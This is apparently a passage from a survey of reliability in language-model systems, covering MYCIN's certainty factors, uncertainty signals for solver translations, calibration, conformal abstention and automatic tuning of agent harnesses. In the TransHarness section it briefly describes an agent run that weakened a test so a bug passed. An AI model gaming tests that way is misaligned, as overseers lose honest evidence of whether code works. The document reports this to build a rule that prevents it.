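The solver's two verdicts may also deserve different amounts of trust. Suppose that half of 100 questions have the answer "yes", that 80 translations are faithful, and that the solver answers "no" for nine out of ten of the 20 unfaithful ones, because a missing premise usually breaks a proof. The solver then answers "yes" 42 times and is right 41 times, or 98 per cent. It answers "no" 58 times and is right 49 times, or 84 per cent. Overall accuracy is 90 per cent, but a team that measured only this figure would trust "no" too much and "yes" too little.

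Someone therefore has to estimate f for the task in question. The solver helps little because it accepts errors of meaning. The survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) describes checking for these errors as an open challenge.

The difficulty disappears when the final check works on the original object instead of a translation of it. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) presents LORIS, a system that searches for loop invariants, statements that stay true each time a program repeats a loop. A language model translates its own reasoning into logic so that a solver can find mistakes in it, and this translation is sometimes wrong. Frama-C, a verification tool, then checks every proposed invariant against the program itself, so a bad translation can delay the search but can't cause the system to accept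 a wrong invariant.

### MYCIN's certainty factors

In the 1970s, the builders of MYCIN had to combine uncertain conclusions from hand-written medical rules. They gave each rule a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1 for how strongly the evidence should lower or raise belief in the conclusion. *The Certainty-Factor Model* (Heckerman, 2016) demonstrates the arithmetic with a story about Sherlock Holmes. Dr Watson, who likes practical jokes, and Mrs Gibbons, a more reliable neighbour, both phone to say that Holmes's burglar alarm is ringing. The rule from Watson's call to "alarm" has a factor of 0.5, the rule from Gibbons's call to "alarm" has 0.9, and the rule from "alarm" to "burglary" has 0.99.

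When two rules with positive factors x and y support the same conclusion, their combined factor is x + y − xy. The two calls give 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.95 for "alarm". Factors multiply along a chain, so "burglary" gets 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.94. When a rule needs several conditions, the model takes the smallest of their factors. If the ten contract facts each had a factor of 0.95, the result would be 0.95, which matches the optimistic end of the range for probabilities.

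A certainty factor measures a change in belief rather than a probability. Adams (1976), in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, pointed out that this could put diagnoses in the wrong order. By the original definition, the factor for supporting evidence is the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. If evidence raises the probability of one diagnosis from 80 to 90 per cent and of another from 20 to 80 per cent, the first gets a factor of 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5 and the second gets 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, even though the second is still less probable.

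Heckerman (1985), in *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, showed that this definition was inconsistent with MYCIN's combination rules, and that a new definition based on the likelihood ratio λ could fit them. λ is the probability of the evidence if the conclusion is true divided by its probability if the conclusion is false. In one version, the factor for supporting evidence is 1 − 1/λ, so Watson's 0.5 means λ = 2 and Gibbons's 0.9 means λ = 10. By Bayes' theorem, the ratios of independent pieces of evidence multiply, so the two calls together have λ = 20 and a factor of 1 − 1/20 = 0.95, the same value that MYCIN's formula gives.

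This works only if the pieces of evidence are independent of one another, both when the conclusion is true and when it is false. The rules must also form a tree, with no fact supporting a conclusion by two routes. Heckerman judged that practical applications rarely meet these conditions.

For example, if radio, television and a newspaper each report thousands of deaths at Chernobyl, and each report has a factor of 0.6, the formula gives 1 − 0.4³ = 0.94. But if all three reports came from the same telephone interview, the factor should stay at 0.6. Heckerman also describes a case where Holmes hears on the radio that there has been an earthquake, which can set off the alarm. Holmes should now be surer that the alarm rang and less sure of a burglary, but the rules pass on the increased belief in the alarm and so raise belief in a burglary too.

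A factor also leaves out how likely the conclusion was before the evidence. A factor of 0.9 multiplies the odds by 10. If a disease affects half of the patients who come to a clinic, such evidence makes it 91 per cent likely that a patient has it. If the disease affects 1 per cent, the same evidence makes it only 9 per cent likely. A hospital that adopted the rules from a place where the disease was more or less common would have to interpret the same factor differently.

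MYCIN nevertheless made good decisions. The team's own review, *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, describes a 1979 experiment in which team members Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper rounded every factor to a coarser scale and reran ten meningitis cases. With steps of 0.2, the list of suspected organisms changed in three cases and the treatment in none. With only 0, 0.5 and 1 available, the list changed in nine cases but the treatment in only three. Chains of rules in MYCIN were short, a single rule often settled a conclusion, and one drug often covers many organisms. These are properties of the medical problem and the rule set, and Adams warned that the model could not do as well in many other fields.

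The numbers also depended on one another. MYCIN ignored any condition with a factor of 0.2 or less, because its builders wanted to avoid pointless questions. Under the original formula, eight or nine supporting rules could bring a conclusion to 0.999, and one opposing rule of 0.8 could then reduce it to 0.199, just below the cut-off. The team changed the formula in about 1977, and the same evidence then gave about 0.99.

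Victor Yu, who wrote the meningitis rules, had chosen many factors between 0.05 and 0.2 so that small pieces of evidence would together exceed the cut-off. In emails from 1976, Clancey doubted that anybody could give such small pieces a fixed weight regardless of the rest of the case. Jan Aikins, another member of the team, wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without harming the system. Edward Shortliffe, who had helped to invent the model, later recommended replacing it. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, he and Heckerman favour networks that state explicitly which facts depend on which.

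### Predicting when a translated program is wrong

In current systems that use language models, engineers can ask the model for several translations and compare them, which gives them a signal MYCIN lacked. Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty*, tested whether such signals reveal wrong answers. They gave five language models questions from four datasets and took five samples per question. Each model answered both in prose and by writing a logic program for Z3, a widely used solver.

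StrategyQA consists of yes/no questions that require general knowledge. ProntoQA and ProofWriter state their facts and rules in simple English, so the answer follows from the text. FOLIO contains more natural sentences, which people have paired with first-order logic formulas. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first in prose and then through Z3.

| Model | StrategyQA | ProntoQA | ProofWriter | FOLIO |
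|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 78.3 → 79.8 | 100.0 → 99.8 | 88.9 → 94.2 | 94.5 → 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 82.9 → 67.2 | 100.0 → 45.0 | 80.6 → 58.0 | 93.3 → 59.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 85.8 → 77.6 | 99.4 → 74.4 | 94.2 → 49.4 | 92.5 → 52.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.9 → 53.6 | 98.2 → 90.0 | 49.0 → 66.6 | 90.1 → 56.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 67.6 → 45.0 | 99.8 → 99.8 | 40.6 → 75.4 | 90.2 → 73.2 |

The study's abstract reports these results as +34.8 per cent on logical tasks and −44.5 per cent on factual ones. Both figures are actually percentage points, and they come from different models. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite gained 34.8 points on ProofWriter, and o3-mini lost 44.5 on FOLIO, which is a logic dataset. Other models lost more. DeepSeek-v3 lost 55 points on ProntoQA, and DeepSeek R1 lost 44.9 on ProofWriter, the dataset where the solver is supposed to help. The solver did better than prose in four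 of the twenty combinations, tied in one and did worse in fifteen. It helped most where the model was weak in prose.

DeepSeek-v3's 45 per cent on ProntoQA also casts doubt on the assumption that r = 0.5, under which accuracy on true/false questions can't fall below 50 per cent. Either its mistranslated programs gave the wrong answer more than half the time, or some programs failed to run and were counted as wrong.

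Ganguly and colleagues then looked for signals that separate right solver answers from wrong ones. They measured each signal by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Signals based on the probabilities DeepSeek-v3 gave to its own words scored only 0.52 to 0.70.

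The team derived its own signals from the structure of the sampled programs, parsing them with the grammar of the solver's language and counting how often the model used each grammar rule. If the model keeps using different constructions, the distribution over rules is spread out and its entropy is high. For example, the model formalised "Everyone who studies math or physics and works hard will succeed" in several ways. The table compares this grammar entropy with simpler signals.

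| Signal (AUROC) | o3-mini, StrategyQA | DeepSeek-v3, StrategyQA | o3-mini, ProofWriter | Flash Lite, ProofWriter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar entropy | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| Agreement among prose answers | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Agreement among solver answers | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Trained combination of many signals | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.76 |

Ganguly and colleagues conclude that which signal is useful depends on the task. It also depends on the model. On ProofWriter, grammar entropy was nearly perfect for o3-mini and nearly useless for Flash Lite. Even the 0.93 result had an expected calibration error of 0.44. The signal ranked the answers well, but its values did not match the probability of an error.

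The evidence for the 0.93 is thin. The study used 100 questions for each combination, and o3-mini answered about 94 per cent of ProofWriter questions correctly through the solver. The published scores in that column match what one wrong answer among about 94 programs would produce. The study also reports that withholding uncertain answers cut errors by 14 to 100 per cent, but with so few errors, a 100 per cent cut can mean withholding one answer.

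All five models are now far behind the best ones, so their accuracies are weak evidence of how well current models translate. Nobody appears to have repeated the study with models from 2026. The closest recent work is CPUNeSy, in which Li and colleagues withheld an answer unless two translations led to the same result. With DeepSeek, the system answered 66.6 per cent of the medical calculations and got 95.2 per cent of those right. On contracts, it answered 79.9 per cent of the questions and got 88.7 per cent of those right. Its answers were therefore wrong more than twice as often on contracts as on medical calculations, with the same model and much the same safeguard.

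Li and colleagues passed the withheld questions to the same model for an ordinary prose answer, which raised overall accuracy with DeepSeek from 63.5 to 90.4 per cent on the medical calculations and from 70.9 to 83.3 per cent on contracts. No formal derivation supports these additional answers.

Adding more translations helps only with random errors. If a model misreads 8 per cent of questions in the same way every time, a majority vote gives the wrong answer to those questions. Li and colleagues found this pattern when they compared five models on legal questions. The system beat the better of two purely neural methods with two models whose errors varied between attempts, but did worse than that method with DeepSeek and Qwen2.5-72B, which tended to repeat their errors.

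### Temperatures and thresholds

Engineers often correct a network's confidence after training by temperature scaling. They divide the network's raw scores by a number T, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities, and choose the T that gives the best fit on held-out examples. For a choice between two options with a score difference z, this means:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

With T = 1, the confidence does not change. With T = 2, a confidence of 90 per cent becomes 75 per cent, because the odds of 9 to 1 shrink to their square root, 3 to 1. This is the correction needed for a network that is right only 75 per cent of the time when it reports 90 per cent confidence. The network still picks the same option, so its accuracy stays the same.

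The correction is specific to the data used to fit it. If the network moves to a domain where it is right only 60 per cent of the time when its raw confidence is 90 per cent, its corrected confidence will still be 75 per cent. The right temperature for that domain is about 5.4. If the network is instead right 90 per cent of the time at that raw confidence, the old correction makes it underconfident.

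*I-CALM* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini had similar calibration across most subjects of MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, but was notably worse in law and engineering. Rewording the prompt made little difference. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested recalibration across languages and datasets. A version built on the model's token probabilities worked well on familiar data, but when it was moved from one set of maths problems to another, it did worse than the raw probabilities it was meant to correct. A version with a learned first stage transferred well. When the language changed, its average calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the raw probabilities.

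A system can also abstain, answering only when its confidence passes a threshold. The usual aim is to keep the error rate among its answers below some limit, such as 10 per cent. Suppose that, at a given threshold, a model is wrong on 2 per cent of the easy questions it answers and 20 per cent of the hard ones. If 80 per cent of its answers are to easy questions, its error rate is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 20 = 5.6 per cent. If 80 per cent are to hard questions, the error rate is 16.4 per cent with the same model and threshold.

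Thresholds do carry over to new data of the same kind. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) repeatedly split a test set in two, chose a threshold on one half for a target abstention rate, and applied it to the other half. The actual rate differed from the target by less than 1.2 percentage points on average. The test measured only how often the model abstained, so it does not show that the error rate would carry over equally well.

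### Abstention with a guarantee

Conformal methods replace a hand-picked threshold with one that has a statistical guarantee. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which an engineer tries many thresholds on questions with known answers. For each threshold, the engineer counts the questions the model would answer and the errors among them, then computes an upper limit on the true error rate, which is higher than the observed rate to allow for luck in the sample. The engineer chooses the most permissive threshold whose upper limit is within the error budget.

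If a sample of n answers contains no errors, the upper limit on the error rate at 90 per cent confidence is 1 − 0.1^(1/n). To certify an error rate of at most 10 per cent, a team needs at least 22 answers without an error. It needs at least 45 for 5 per cent and 230 for 1 per cent. If the sample contains any errors, the team needs a larger sample.

The confidence score does not have to be calibrated for this. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) explains that the method uses the score only to rank answers and sets the threshold from the labelled examples. A signal that ranks answers well but is poorly calibrated, such as o3-mini's grammar entropy, can therefore still be useful.

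The guarantee requires that new questions come from the same source as the labelled ones, and it covers only the average over all new questions. When Salem and colleagues moderately changed the mix of question groups, a single threshold exceeded its error limit in up to 47 per cent of trials.

The proposed remedy is a separate threshold for each group, such as hard questions within one subject, with a stricter standard of proof to account for the number of groups. On ARC, a set of school science questions, two of the three models stayed within the budget in all 500 trials, but the share of questions they answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On MMLU-Pro, the same models either abstained on everything or still exceeded the budget slightly. Using the method also requires a way to tell which group a new question belongs to and labelled examples from that group, which a team entering an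 unfamiliar domain lacks.

*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with thresholds certified for an error rate of at most 10 per cent. The thresholds were tested on nine kinds of shifted data, with three training runs each. The error rate exceeded the limit in 5 of 27 tests with one base model and 3 of 27 with another, although the system answered only 38 and 56 per cent of the questions, respectively. The average error rates were 6.4 and 4.8 per cent, so an average over domains would have hidden the violations. One plausible cause is that the tasks offered different numbers of options. A top probability of 50 per cent is no better than chance with two options but shows a clear preference with ten.

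### One threshold for a whole pipeline

Conformal methods can also address the composition problem directly. Kotte (2026), in *PASC*, studied a pipeline of three neural components that finds names in a text, links each name to a database entry and assigns it a type, such as person or place. Kotte set a separate threshold for each component so that 90 per cent of news texts would pass it. If the components were independent, 72.9 per cent of texts would pass all three thresholds. Without assuming independence, the figure could be anywhere from 70 to 90 per cent. The measured figure was 86.5 per cent, near the top of that range, because the components failed on the same difficult texts. When Kotte sorted the texts by the name finder's confidence, all of the easiest four-fifths passed, but only 30 per cent of the hardest fifth did.

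With thresholds set on news, the share of texts that passed all three fell to 64.8 per cent on Twitter posts and 59.0 per cent on Wikipedia. Kotte compared two ways to restore the target of 90 per cent. One divides the 10 per cent error allowance among the three components, using the same sum argument as the lower bound for the ten facts. The other, called PASC, sets a single threshold on the worst of each text's three scores. This works because all three scores are below a threshold exactly when the worst one is. On news, dividing the allowance gave 93.4 per cent and PASC gave 96.4 per cent. Both methods gave 100 per cent on Twitter and Wikipedia.

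Kotte defines each score as a component's confidence in its own output, without reference to the correct answer. A text passes if every component's confidence is close to its usual level on news. The 100 per cent pass rate therefore means that the looser thresholds let every text through, not that the pipeline's output was right. The experiment is good evidence about how thresholds combine but weak evidence about accuracy in a new domain.

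Another approach calibrates the final answer rather than each component. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) argues that methods for single answers miss the uncertainty that builds up when a language model works through many steps with tools. Its method collects confidence signals from the complete run and trains a predictor of whether the run will succeed. This allows for errors that coincide or cancel out, without modeling them explicitly. Training requires complete runs with known outcomes, and checking whether the predictor's confidence still holds in a new domain requires collecting such runs there.

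## Hand-written control code and its transfer to new tasks

A threshold for abstaining takes effect only when someone writes it into the harness, the code around a language model. The harness also holds the retry limits, quotation checks and prompt instructions. The builders of MYCIN wrote their rules of thumb as medical knowledge. In newer systems, most of the heuristics are in the harness, because the language model supplies most of the knowledge and the solver, if there is one, follows exact rules.

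### What a harness contains

*Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) divides the contents of a harness into tools, skills and logic. Tools are programs that the model can call, such as a test runner. Skills are written procedures that the model can look up, such as how to track down a memory error. Logic determines what happens next, and includes the standing instructions in the prompt, the loop that calls the model repeatedly and the checks that a result must pass.

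A small harness for a model that fixes software bugs might look like this:

```
history = [instructions, bug report]
repeat up to 50 times:
    if history is longer than 175,000 characters:
        delete the oldest messages after the bug report
    action = model(history)
    if action is "finished":
        if the tests have run since the last edit:
            return the code
        add "Run the tests before you finish" to history
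    else:
        output = run(action)
        add action and the last 200 lines of output to history
return the code as it stands
```

Several of these lines rest on assumptions about the task. The limit of 50 steps stops a model that is stuck in a loop, but it also cuts off a job that needs 60. Deleting old messages keeps the history short enough for the model to read, but it removes early discoveries along with early mistakes. Keeping the last 200 lines of output usually works for a test runner, which prints its summary at the end, but it can hide the most important error from a compiler, which often prints that error first. The check before finishing assumes that the project has tests.

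Like the retry rule for the farm puzzle, any of these guesses can be wrong on a new kind of task without causing an error message.

### How people and programs tune it

Developers usually tune a harness by hand. They read the records of past runs, work out why some failed and edit the code, and they often have to start again when a new model arrives, as Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harness Compass*.

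Meta-Harness, a search method from 2026, gives this job to a coding agent, a language model that can read files and write and run code. The agent reads the code, scores and run records of earlier harnesses, diagnoses failures and writes a new version. The search program tests this version on practice tasks and stores the results for the next round. The model that solves the tasks stays the same. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) ran the search for 20 rounds with up to two new versions in each, using Claude Opus 5 as the coding agent, then chose a version by its score on validation tasks.

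In one of their examples, editing the harness helped a model answer a question from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one article. The original harness searches for articles, asks the model for a second query, searches again and has the model answer. The example depended on the producer of the film *Blow Out*, but the model's second query merely restated the question. In 128 attempts, the search never found the article on the producer, George Litto. The tuned harness had the model search for the person it had just identified. The search then found the article in 125 of 128 attempts, and the model answered correctly in 122.

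Average gains can also be large. Zhang and colleagues' search method raised GPT-5.4's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, from 54 to 66 per cent in five rounds, starting from a harness whose only tool was a shell command.

The search keeps any edit that raises the score, even one that works only because of a quirk in the practice tasks. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TransHarness*, used Meta-Harness to tune a harness on 100 software tasks and gained 2.0 percentage points on them. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long engineering jobs that shares no code repositories with the practice set, the tuned harness scored 4.1 points lower than the original.

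### Rescues and regressions

Any change to a harness can rescue tasks that used to fail and break tasks that used to succeed. Let p be the share of tasks solved before the change. Let r, the rescue rate, be the share of the failures that the change turns into successes, and let q, the regression rate, be the share of the successes that it turns into failures. Failures make up 1 − p of all tasks, so the rescues add (1 − p) × r to the score. Successes make up p, so the regressions subtract p × q:

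gain = (1 − p) r − p q

Tasks whose outcome stays the same contribute nothing. The gain is positive only if

q < r × (1 − p) / p

and it can never exceed 1 − p, the share of tasks that were failing.

Suppose a new rule fixes half of a model's failures and breaks a tenth of its successes. If the model solves 50 per cent of its tasks, the rule adds 25 percentage points and removes 5, a gain of 20. If the model solves 90 per cent, the rule adds 5 points and removes 9, a loss of 4, because the stronger model has fewer failures to fix and more successes to break. To help the weaker model, a rule only has to break a smaller share of successes than the share of failures it fixes, but to help the stronger one, it has to break less than a ninth of that share.

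Xia and colleagues compared four automatic methods on DeepSWE. All four started from the same simple harness and model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which together solved 73.2 per cent of the tasks (p). The researchers report rescues and regressions as shares of all runs, (1 − p)r and pq. Dividing the rescue share by 26.8 per cent gives r, the fraction of failures rescued, and dividing the regression share by 73.2 per cent gives q, the fraction of successes lost.

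| Method | Rescued, points | Broken, points | Rescue rate r | Regression rate q | Score after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | 12.7 | 16.8 | 47% | 23% | 69.0% |
| Self-Harness | 13.3 | 13.0 | 50% | 18% | 73.5% |
| RRSI | 11.5 | 11.2 | 43% | 15% | 73.5% |
| TransHarness | 13.0 | 9.7 | 49% | 13% | 76.4% |

For Meta-Harness, the formula gives 0.268 × 0.474 − 0.732 × 0.230 = −0.041, a loss of 4.1 points. At its rescue rate of 47 per cent, it would have gained only if its regression rate had been below about 17 per cent, but the rate was 23 per cent. TransHarness gained 3.2 points, or 3.3 when calculated from the rounded figures (13.0 − 9.7). The four methods rescued similar numbers of runs, and their scores differ mostly because of how many previously successful runs they caused to fail.

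A method's gain falls to zero when the base score reaches p = r / (r + q), which is 67 per cent for Meta-Harness and 79 per cent for TransHarness. Both figures assume that the rates stay the same for a stronger model, which is optimistic because its remaining failures are probably harder to rescue.

Some rescues and regressions are luck, because an agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next with the same harness. This luck cancels out on average, but it makes small gains hard to measure.

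### How TransHarness limits the damage

TransHarness runs the original harness three times on each of 100 practice tasks and looks for tasks with both a successful and a failed run. A language model compares the two runs, identifies the decision that separated them, and writes a rule consisting of a trigger and a piece of advice. In one pair, the successful run fixed the bug and the failed run weakened the test that exposed it. The resulting rule makes the agent check any change to a test against the requirements of the task.

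A reviewer then narrows each rule. Under one draft rule, the agent had to run the existing tests before finishing and fix any failures. The reviewer found a run in which the agent had rightly left an unrelated failure alone, so under the final rule the agent fixes only the failures its own change caused and reports the others.

TransHarness also replays each trigger on stored runs of other practice tasks. It rejects rules that would fire in both runs of at least 90 per cent of the pairs, because they would interrupt nearly every run. It also rejects rules that single out successful runs more often than failed ones. A final check removes rules that depend on the solution to the task they came from. Seven rules remained for DeepSeek.

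Xia and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered by changing them. When the harness gave the same advice at the first opportunity instead of waiting for the trigger, the score fell to 72.6 per cent, slightly below the untuned harness. When the rules kept their triggers but prescribed a particular correction instead of telling the agent to reconsider the evidence, the score fell to 65.5 per cent. A separate set of fourteen rules that had not gone through the review scored 67.3 per cent. A fixed correction suits the task it came from, but advice to check something can lead to a different correction on each new task.

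Only the rules built from 75 or 100 practice tasks raised the harness's score on DeepSWE. With rules built from 25 or 50 tasks, it scored 69.9 and 70.8 per cent, below its starting score. The 50-task rules fixed more failed runs than the 100-task rules, but they also lost 17.1 points by breaking runs that had succeeded, compared with 9.7.

The measured gains are small. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the DeepSeek result on DeepSWE runs from −2.4 to +8.8 points, so the data do not exclude a loss. The largest gain on a second benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, was from 89.9 to 95.5 per cent, with an interval of −1.1 to +12.4 points. The results taken together are stronger evidence for TransHarness. Xia and colleagues tuned a separate harness for each of six pairings of a model with a starting harness and tested them on both benchmarks. All twelve scores rose, by 1.1 to 7.9 points, although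 the results are not independent because the pairings share test tasks.

### More tasks, or the same tasks more often

A harness can score higher because it solves more kinds of task, which Kim and colleagues call expansion, or because it solves the same tasks more reliably, which they call elicitation. They separate the two effects by comparing pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt, with pass@k for large k, which measures how many tasks the system can solve at all.

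On a set of ten tasks, one harness might solve five every time and never solve the others, so it would score 50 per cent however many attempts it gets. Another might have a one-in-ten chance on each of eight tasks and no chance on the other two. On average, it would score 8 per cent with a single attempt and almost 80 per cent with 64 attempts.

To estimate pass@k, Kim and colleagues run each task n times and count the successes, c. The chance that k of these runs, picked at random, include at least one success is

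1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With four runs and one success, for example, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50 per cent. The score for a benchmark is the average over its tasks.

A single harness for GPT-OSS-20B was tuned on three text classification tasks: naming a disease from a description of symptoms, predicting the criminal charges in a legal case (LawBench), and predicting the ingredients of a chemical reaction. On LawBench, tuning raised pass@1 by 25.14 points but raised pass@64, the share of cases solved at least once in 64 attempts, by only 3. The original harness had solved 53 of the 100 cases at least once. The tuned harness still solved 49 of these, lost 4 and solved 7 new ones. The 49 retained cases account for 21 of the 25 points gained at pass@1, so tuning mostly elicited abilities the model already had.

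On a single attempt at LawBench, the tuned 20B system beat GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model running with the original harness, by 16 points. The lead disappeared by the eleventh attempt, and after 64 attempts the larger model had solved 60 per cent of the cases and the tuned system 56 per cent.

Harness edits can also expand the set of tasks a system can solve, mainly when the system interacts with an external environment. On the George Litto question, for example, the new search found an article that the original harness never found in 128 attempts. On the hard tasks in AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated phone and web applications, the original harness solved 82.5 per cent of tasks at least once in 128 attempts, and two tuned harnesses solved 88.9 and 92.1 per cent. When the input is a fixed text, such as a legal case, the harness can only present the same information differently.

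Even in an interactive setting, tuning the harness helped the model solve few additional hard tasks. With its original harness, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B solved 70.7 per cent of hard HotpotQA questions in 128 attempts. With two tuned harnesses it solved 70.7 and 73.2 per cent, while the 32-billion-parameter version of the model solved 78.0 per cent. Kim and colleagues then repeated the search with more hard questions in the practice set. The success rate on a single attempt rose from 56.9 to 59.3 per cent, about the same as the larger model's, but the share solved in 128 attempts remained at 73.2 per cent.

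Whether to use a harness that makes successes more frequent but loses some tasks altogether depends on whether the answers can be checked. A system with an exact checker, such as AlphaGeometry, needs only one correct attempt per problem, so such a harness may not be worth using. Most questions about contracts have no such checker, so the user gets a single attempt, and what matters is how reliably the harness elicits a correct answer.

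### A tuned harness on three new datasets

Kim and colleagues then tested the text classification harness on three datasets not used in the tuning. FiNER involves identifying the type of a number in a financial report, GoEmotions the emotion in a comment, and Banking77 the purpose of a bank customer's message. Both the original and the tuned harness received labelled examples from the new dataset. After 64 attempts, the tuned harness solved fewer questions than the original on all three, by 6, 8 and 11.3 points. It was slightly ahead on FiNER and GoEmotions after one attempt, but behind from the second attempt on.

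The code contains a likely reason. The original harness puts labelled examples into the prompt and asks for an answer. The tuned harness looks at the labels in those examples and chooses among three prompts:

```
if the labels are long on average (over 40):
    use the prompt for long labels
else if there are at least 30 different labels:
    use the catalogue prompt
else:
    use the plain prompt
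```

The catalogue prompt lets the model give several labels separated by semicolons. This suits LawBench, where one case can involve several charges. Banking77 also has many labels, so the code uses the same prompt, even though each of its messages has exactly one correct label. For the message "I need a new card and I live in the United States", the system answered with both "order physical card" and "country support". This counted as wrong because the only correct label was "country support".

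In the practice data, long lists of labels appeared with questions that have several answers, and the search turned this coincidence into a rule. The rule is the same on every attempt, so a wrong choice of prompt affects all 64. Kim and colleagues explain the results on the new datasets this way, but their only example comes from Banking77.

The result is limited to a single tuned harness, a small model, and test sets of 100 to 150 questions, so the largest loss is 17 questions. The original harness also picks new examples for every attempt, and this variety may help it at large k, as varied guesses helped the geometry systems.

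### Keeping general rules apart from local ones

Yu and colleagues tried to prevent this kind of failure by putting edits that should help on any task into a general part of the harness and edits that depend on the benchmark into a separate part. For example, building and running code inside a container (an isolated environment on the same computer) is useful for almost any programming task, but the choice of container and the way to shut it down depend on the benchmark. Shortening a tool's output is also a general technique, but the lines that are safe to cut differ between a compiler log and a test report.

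Harmony Harness uses a language model to diagnose failures, write an edit and assign it to either the general part of the system or the more specific part. The model can move an edit later if it turns out to be more or less general than it seemed. For each task, another call to a language model picks the components that seem relevant and arranges them into a plan. On a new benchmark, the system loads only the general part.

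The system also tunes for both working code and resistance to attack. It keeps several harnesses, each of which balances these goals differently. An edited version replaces a harness only if it improves whichever goal is furthest from its target, after weighting. A change that makes code safer by breaking its functions is therefore unlikely to be kept.

Yu and colleagues tuned harnesses on two secure-programming benchmarks, SecRepoBench and BaxBench, then tested each harness on the other benchmark without further tuning. The table gives the percentage of tasks for which the code both worked and resisted attack.

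| Tested on | Untuned harness | Meta-Harness, tuned on the other benchmark | Harmony Harness, tuned on the other benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench (28 tasks) | 42.9 | 39.3 | 57.1 |
| SecRepoBench (30 tasks) | 46.7 | 36.7 | 70.0 |

Harmony Harness gained 14.2 points on BaxBench and 23.3 on SecRepoBench, where it came close to the 76.7 per cent it reached when tuned on SecRepoBench itself. With so few tasks, these gains amount to about four and seven extra tasks. The harness tuned on BaxBench also gained 14.3 points on a larger test, CWEval, which has 357 short programming tasks in five languages. Results improved in all five languages, including C and C++, which do not occur in BaxBench. Security rose by 15.5 points, but the code worked 2.0 points less often.

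The transfer was partial even within one benchmark. On SecRepoBench tasks with crash types absent from the practice set, Harmony Harness kept 55 per cent of its security gain. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which combines both goals into one score and rewrites the whole harness at once, gained 20 points on the practice tasks but kept none of that gain on the new crash types.

Yu and colleagues attribute the transfer to the separation of general and local rules. This is plausible, but Harmony Harness also differs from Meta-Harness in other ways, including the two goals and the plan for each task. When Yu and colleagues added the parts one at a time on SecRepoBench, storing edits in separate parts raised the score from 63.3 to 66.7 per cent, and planning for each task raised it to 76.7. These figures come from the benchmark used for tuning. Removing only the separation and then testing the harness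 on a new benchmark would be more convincing.

Zhang and colleagues are stricter and prohibit local rules. Their system rejects any edit that names a particular task or test, and any code branch that depends on words found only in certain tasks. Advice to the model must go into the prompt or memory, where the model can ignore it if it does not apply, because a rule written as code may fire on unrelated tasks. They report that the resulting harness also worked on tasks outside the practice set. A ban on naming tasks would probably not have caught the Banking77 mistake, however, because a rule about the number of labels mentions no particular task and looks general.

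### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 shows most clearly how much a harness can matter, because its organisers run the same model in two different harnesses. The benchmark is a set of small turn-based games on a grid. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all the games, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people.

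OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent in November 2026, according to the results table of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark. That run used a harness adapted to OpenAI's models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the same model scored 70.3 per cent in the standard harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon dropped from 97.5 to 49.8 per cent. The model with the highest score also depends on the harness. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard harness with 81.2 per cent, but its highest score in the results table is 97.72 per cent, below GPT-6.2's 100.

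The two harnesses differ mainly in what the model can remember between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an analysis of an earlier model, describes a Standard harness that carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations so the model can continue from the summary. The table shows GPT-6 Astra's scores at different reasoning settings.

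| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the Standard harness, the score depended heavily on how much the model reasoned, but with the adapter it hardly changed. On games the model solved in both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49 per cent fewer tokens.

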